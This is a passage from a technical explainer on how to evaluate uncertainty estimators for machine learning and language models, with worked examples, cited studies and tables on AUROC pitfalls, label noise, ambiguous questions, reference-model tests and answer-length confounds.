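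AUROC is a poor measure for this comparison because the two models make different mistakes. In this invented example, each system withholds the 30 answers out of 100 that it is least certain about:

| | Smaller model with the new estimator | Larger model with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong answers among the 30 withheld | 25 | 10 |
| AUROC of the decision to withhold | 0.77 | 0.63 |
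| Error rate among the 70 given | 21% | 14% |

The smaller model's estimator is better at finding that model's errors, but the larger model gives users fewer wrong answers. The smaller model might still be preferable if the developer wants to know which facts to look up.

### Adding data, then adding noise

An estimate of epistemic uncertainty should fall as the model learns from more data. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) reported an early test in which the average epistemic estimate fell with larger training sets, while the aleatoric estimate stayed about the same.

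The rule holds only on average, so the check needs many inputs. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proves that mutual information doesn't rise in expectation when new random examples arrive, but a surprising example can still raise it. Suppose a model puts 99% of its weight on the hypothesis that "yes" has a probability of 95%, and 1% on the hypothesis that it has a probability of 5%. Observing one "no" raises the mutual information from 0.026 to 0.295 nats.

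Testing whether an epistemic estimate falls with more data also requires a control, because total uncertainty falls with more data too. de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) call this the "Total Uncertainty Trap" in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* and propose two experiments. In the first, they retrain a model on between 1% and 100% of its data, with more passes through the smaller sets so that the model doesn't underfit. In the second, they leave the inputs unchanged and randomly change between 0% and 100% of the labels. An epistemic estimate should fall as data is added in the first experiment and stay roughly level in the second, except at extreme noise levels.

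On CIFAR-10's small photographs, deep ensembles with the entropy-based split came closest. Their epistemic estimates fell consistently with more data and changed relatively little with label noise. Monte Carlo dropout's estimates also fell with more data under the entropy-based split, but they did not fall consistently when de Jong and colleagues calculated them from the variance of the network's raw scores. The formula can therefore matter as much as the choice of members.

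The entropy-based split can understate epistemic uncertainty when noise is high. For a yes/no question, the total entropy can't exceed 0.693 nats, so if the members' average entropy is 0.6 nats, the disagreement between them can't exceed 0.093, however high the true epistemic uncertainty is. With completely random labels, the epistemic estimates did fall.

*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) also lists the expectation that epistemic uncertainty rises with the number of parameters, because a larger model can fit the same data in more ways. This is a doubtful test for language models. Larger ones disagree with each other less and have lower reducible loss, so an estimate that falls with size may be correct.

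Nobody will retrain a large language model on 1% of its data to check an estimator, but fine-tuning can serve the same purpose. A developer could invent several thousand people, write short texts that state their birthdays, and include each birthday 0, 1, 10 or 100 times. A million tokens of such text would take $4.2\times10^{17}$ operations on the reference model, about one fifteen-millionth of its pretraining. The estimated epistemic uncertainty about a birthday should fall as the number of repetitions rises, and stay high for people whose birthdays were never included. For a request to pick a random date, the estimate should be low throughout, even though entropy would be high. A good result would still apply only to what the model learned in fine-tuning, and de Jong and colleagues found that fine-tuned models behaved differently from models trained from scratch.

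### Finding errors with the wrong kind of uncertainty

A score can detect errors well even if it measures only aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a test has 500 factual questions and 500 coin flips to predict. The model answers 450 of the factual questions correctly, gets the other 50 wrong, and predicts about half the flips correctly.

| Score | AUROC for wrong answers |
|---|---|
| High for every coin flip, low for every fact | 0.74 |
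| High for the 50 unknown facts, low for everything else | 0.58 |

The score in the top row detects questions about coins and contains no information about which facts the model has learned. The score in the bottom row identifies every fact the model has not learned, but its AUROC is much lower because most of the errors are unlucky guesses about coins. The top-row score is therefore better for deciding when to withhold an answer, but it is useless for choosing which facts to look up.

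This problem doesn't show up in most question sets because each question has one right answer. The reducible loss is then $-\ln q(\text{right answer})$, where $q$ is the model's prediction. A model that spreads its probability widely must give the right answer a low probability, so high entropy always means high reducible loss.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) shows how this fails when several answers are valid. As with the coin flip and *kichwa*, the same prediction can be perfect for one question and badly wrong for another, and no score computed from that prediction alone can tell the two apart.

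The test used two sets of questions with estimated answer distributions, MAQA* (468 questions) and AmbigQA* (2,553). The estimates come from counting how often Wikipedia states each answer. For an essential component of the fire triangle, Wikipedia mentions heat 31 times, fuel 32 times and oxygen 25 times, so the target probabilities are 35%, 36% and 29%. The table gives the chance that a score correctly ranks two questions by the model's reducible loss, where 0.5 is guessing. The ranges cover six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, except for disagreement, where they cover two ensembles of three models each.

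| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network trained on the model's features | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Many of the scores were worse than guessing on the most ambiguous questions. The drop was smaller on AmbigQA*, which fits with earlier work. *MAQA* (2024), which introduced one of the underlying question sets, observed that most AmbigQA questions really call for a single answer.

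The result looks worse than it would for many uses because error here means any mismatch with the Wikipedia frequencies. A model that answers "oxygen" 98% of the time, and "heat" and "fuel" 1% each, would almost never be wrong, but its reducible loss against those frequencies is 2.2 nats. A user who wants one correct answer doesn't need the model to match the frequencies, even though Tomov and colleagues found similar ones in another collection of text.

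The argument against ensembles should also be qualified. If three members are each certain of a different component, their disagreement is as high as possible, but their average is close to the target. Tomov and colleagues conclude that high disagreement doesn't imply error in the pooled prediction. As explained earlier, though, high disagreement does imply error in the individual members, so it can still show what a single model lacks.

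Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, count any valid answer as correct, which is closer to ordinary use. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single answer, one accepts several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one leaves out something essential, such as which building it refers to. For the last kind, they counted a response as correct only if the model asked for clarification or declined to answer. They tested 16 scores on five models, and these are average prediction–rejection ratios over the models:

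| Score | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single-answer and unclear questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic density, which measures how much probability lies on answers close in meaning to the one given, performed best on single-answer questions but not elsewhere. All 16 scores performed worse on questions with several answers, though their results stayed well above zero, the value for withholding answers at random.

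Uncertainty scores are too high when a question has several valid answers. If a model divides its probability equally among four correct answers, each gets 25% and the uncertainty is 1.39 nats. Unclear questions make the scores too low because the model gives high probability to an answer that fits only one interpretation. At most 3.5% of responses were requests for clarification, but the prompt said to provide only the answer, which probably made such requests less common.

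The drop on questions with several valid answers varied widely between models. With the probability of the answer as the score, the three smaller models averaged 0.57 on single-answer questions and 0.53 on questions with several answers. Combined with the overall averages, these figures imply that the average for the two strongest models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, fell from about 0.60 to 0.24. These two models answered most questions correctly, so more of the variation in their answers was probably between valid answers. If so, the problem will get worse as models improve, although two models are weak evidence for a trend.

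### A stronger model as the reference

Counting answers in Wikipedia works only for short factual questions. For ordinary text, the test that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used to compare spread with entropy needs only a stronger language model. At each point in a text, they compute

$$e(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(r_x\,\|\,q_{m,x}),$$

where $r_x$ is the stronger model's prediction and $q_{m,x}$ is the prediction of member $m$. If the stronger model were perfect, $e(x)$ would be the members' average reducible loss. They then fit each uncertainty score to $e(x)$ on some passages and test it on others.

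The scores tested were the spread, the entropy of one member, and the output of a linear probe on that member's features. For the largest models tested, the table gives each score's $R^2$, the share of the variation in $e(x)$ that the score explains. A negative value means that the predictions were worse than using the average $e(x)$ for every token.

| Family | Reference model | Spread | Entropy | Probe |
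|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | MPT-30B | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| DataDecide, C4 text | OLMo-7B | 0.27 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.54 | 0.10 | −1.35 |
| Delphi | Delphi 25B | 0.35 | 0.12 | −1.59 |

Spread's advantage over entropy in these families emerged at the larger sizes.

The probe's poor results don't contradict the high AUROC that Ahdritz and colleagues reported for probes. Their probes only had to distinguish two clearly separated classes of token, whereas the probes here had to predict a number. For the public models, the probes here also had just 1,152 training examples to fit thousands of weights, while spread and entropy each needed only two fitted constants.

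The results depend on the reference model, as three yes/no examples show:

| True probability of "yes" | Reference | Tested model | Actual reducible loss (nats) | Estimate from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 50% | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| 50% | 70% | 50% | 0 | 0.082 |
| 5% | 95% | 95% | 2.650 | 0 |

In the middle row, the test counts the reference's mistake as the model's. In the bottom row, both models make the same mistake, so the test misses it. This second problem is a particular concern for the Qwen and Delphi results, because a reference from the same family probably shares some of the tested models' errors.

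Ravanbakhsh and colleagues chose MPT-30B as the reference over two other models based on its loss on 16 passages, which they then left out of the test. They also excluded the largest DataDecide models because the reference might not be reliably better than them. A developer can go further by repeating the test with reference models from two unrelated developers and trusting a ranking of estimators only if it holds with both. A developer without a stronger model has to rely on questions with known answers or on facts added during fine-tuning.

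### Signs of failure

Some failures are easy to find with a quick plot before any larger test:

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Heads that agree everywhere | Disagreement on unfamiliar inputs is as low as on training inputs |
| Confidence far from the data | The estimate stays flat or falls as inputs become less like the training data |
| A score that tracks answer length | Answer length alone gets a similar AUROC |
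| A bonus that never decays | The bonus levels off above zero when the same input keeps recurring |

Evidential networks can have a similar problem, as the coin example showed. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) tests its own method for this on CIFAR-10 and finds that the estimate falls as the training set grows.

The effect of answer length is harder to spot because length can also corrupt the labels. If a model gives every token a probability of 90%, a 5-token answer has a probability of 59% and a 50-token answer 0.5%, so the longer one looks far less certain. Many studies label answers by counting the words they share with a reference answer. If the reference is "Paris", the correct reply "The capital of France is the city of Paris" gets an overlap score of 0.2 out of 1, which counts as wrong under the common threshold of 0.5. The uncertainty score and the labels both penalise length, so the uncertainty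 score seems to detect errors.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight uncertainty scores with seven ways of labelling answers as correct or incorrect. Answer length alone did about as well as real uncertainty scores when the labels were based on shared words or similar embeddings, but it ranked last when another language model judged correctness. On 450 answers, model judges agreed with people more than the other labelling methods did. Santilli and colleagues also prove that random labelling errors only add noise or pull AUROC towards 0.5, whereas errors correlated with the uncertainty score can favour one method over another. A model judge can introduce such correlated errors if it also helps to compute the score.

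### Which tests are possible

Someone who can see only a model's outputs can still thoroughly test how well an estimator detects errors. *The Origins of Stochasticity* compared 21 methods on factual questions, mathematics and programming, and the two with the best overall results need only sampled answers, which they compare in pairs for similarity. A user without access to the weights can check for epistemic uncertainty by putting a document containing the missing fact in the prompt and seeing whether the estimate falls. This does not test whether training would also reduce the estimate.

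In the table, each column adds to the tests in the columns to its left.

| Use | Outputs only | With the weights | With the training data too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold doubtful answers | Risk at the planned coverage, compared with answer length and a larger model | Comparison with single-pass entropy and probes | Separate results for common and rare facts |
| Refuse unfamiliar inputs | AUROC on events after the model's release | Overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs | AUROC on inputs confirmed to be absent from the data |
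| Find facts to look up | Fall in the estimate when the prompt supplies the fact | Reference-model test; fine-tuning on invented facts | Estimate against how often the data state each fact |
| Choose examples to label | Labels needed to train a separate model | Labels needed to fine-tune the model itself, compared with entropy and random choice | Retraining on growing shares of the data, then with label noise |
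| Explore, or distrust a learned reward | Quality of the chosen answers, according to an independent judge | Reward gained at equal compute; decay of the bonus on repeated inputs | Bonus against true counts |
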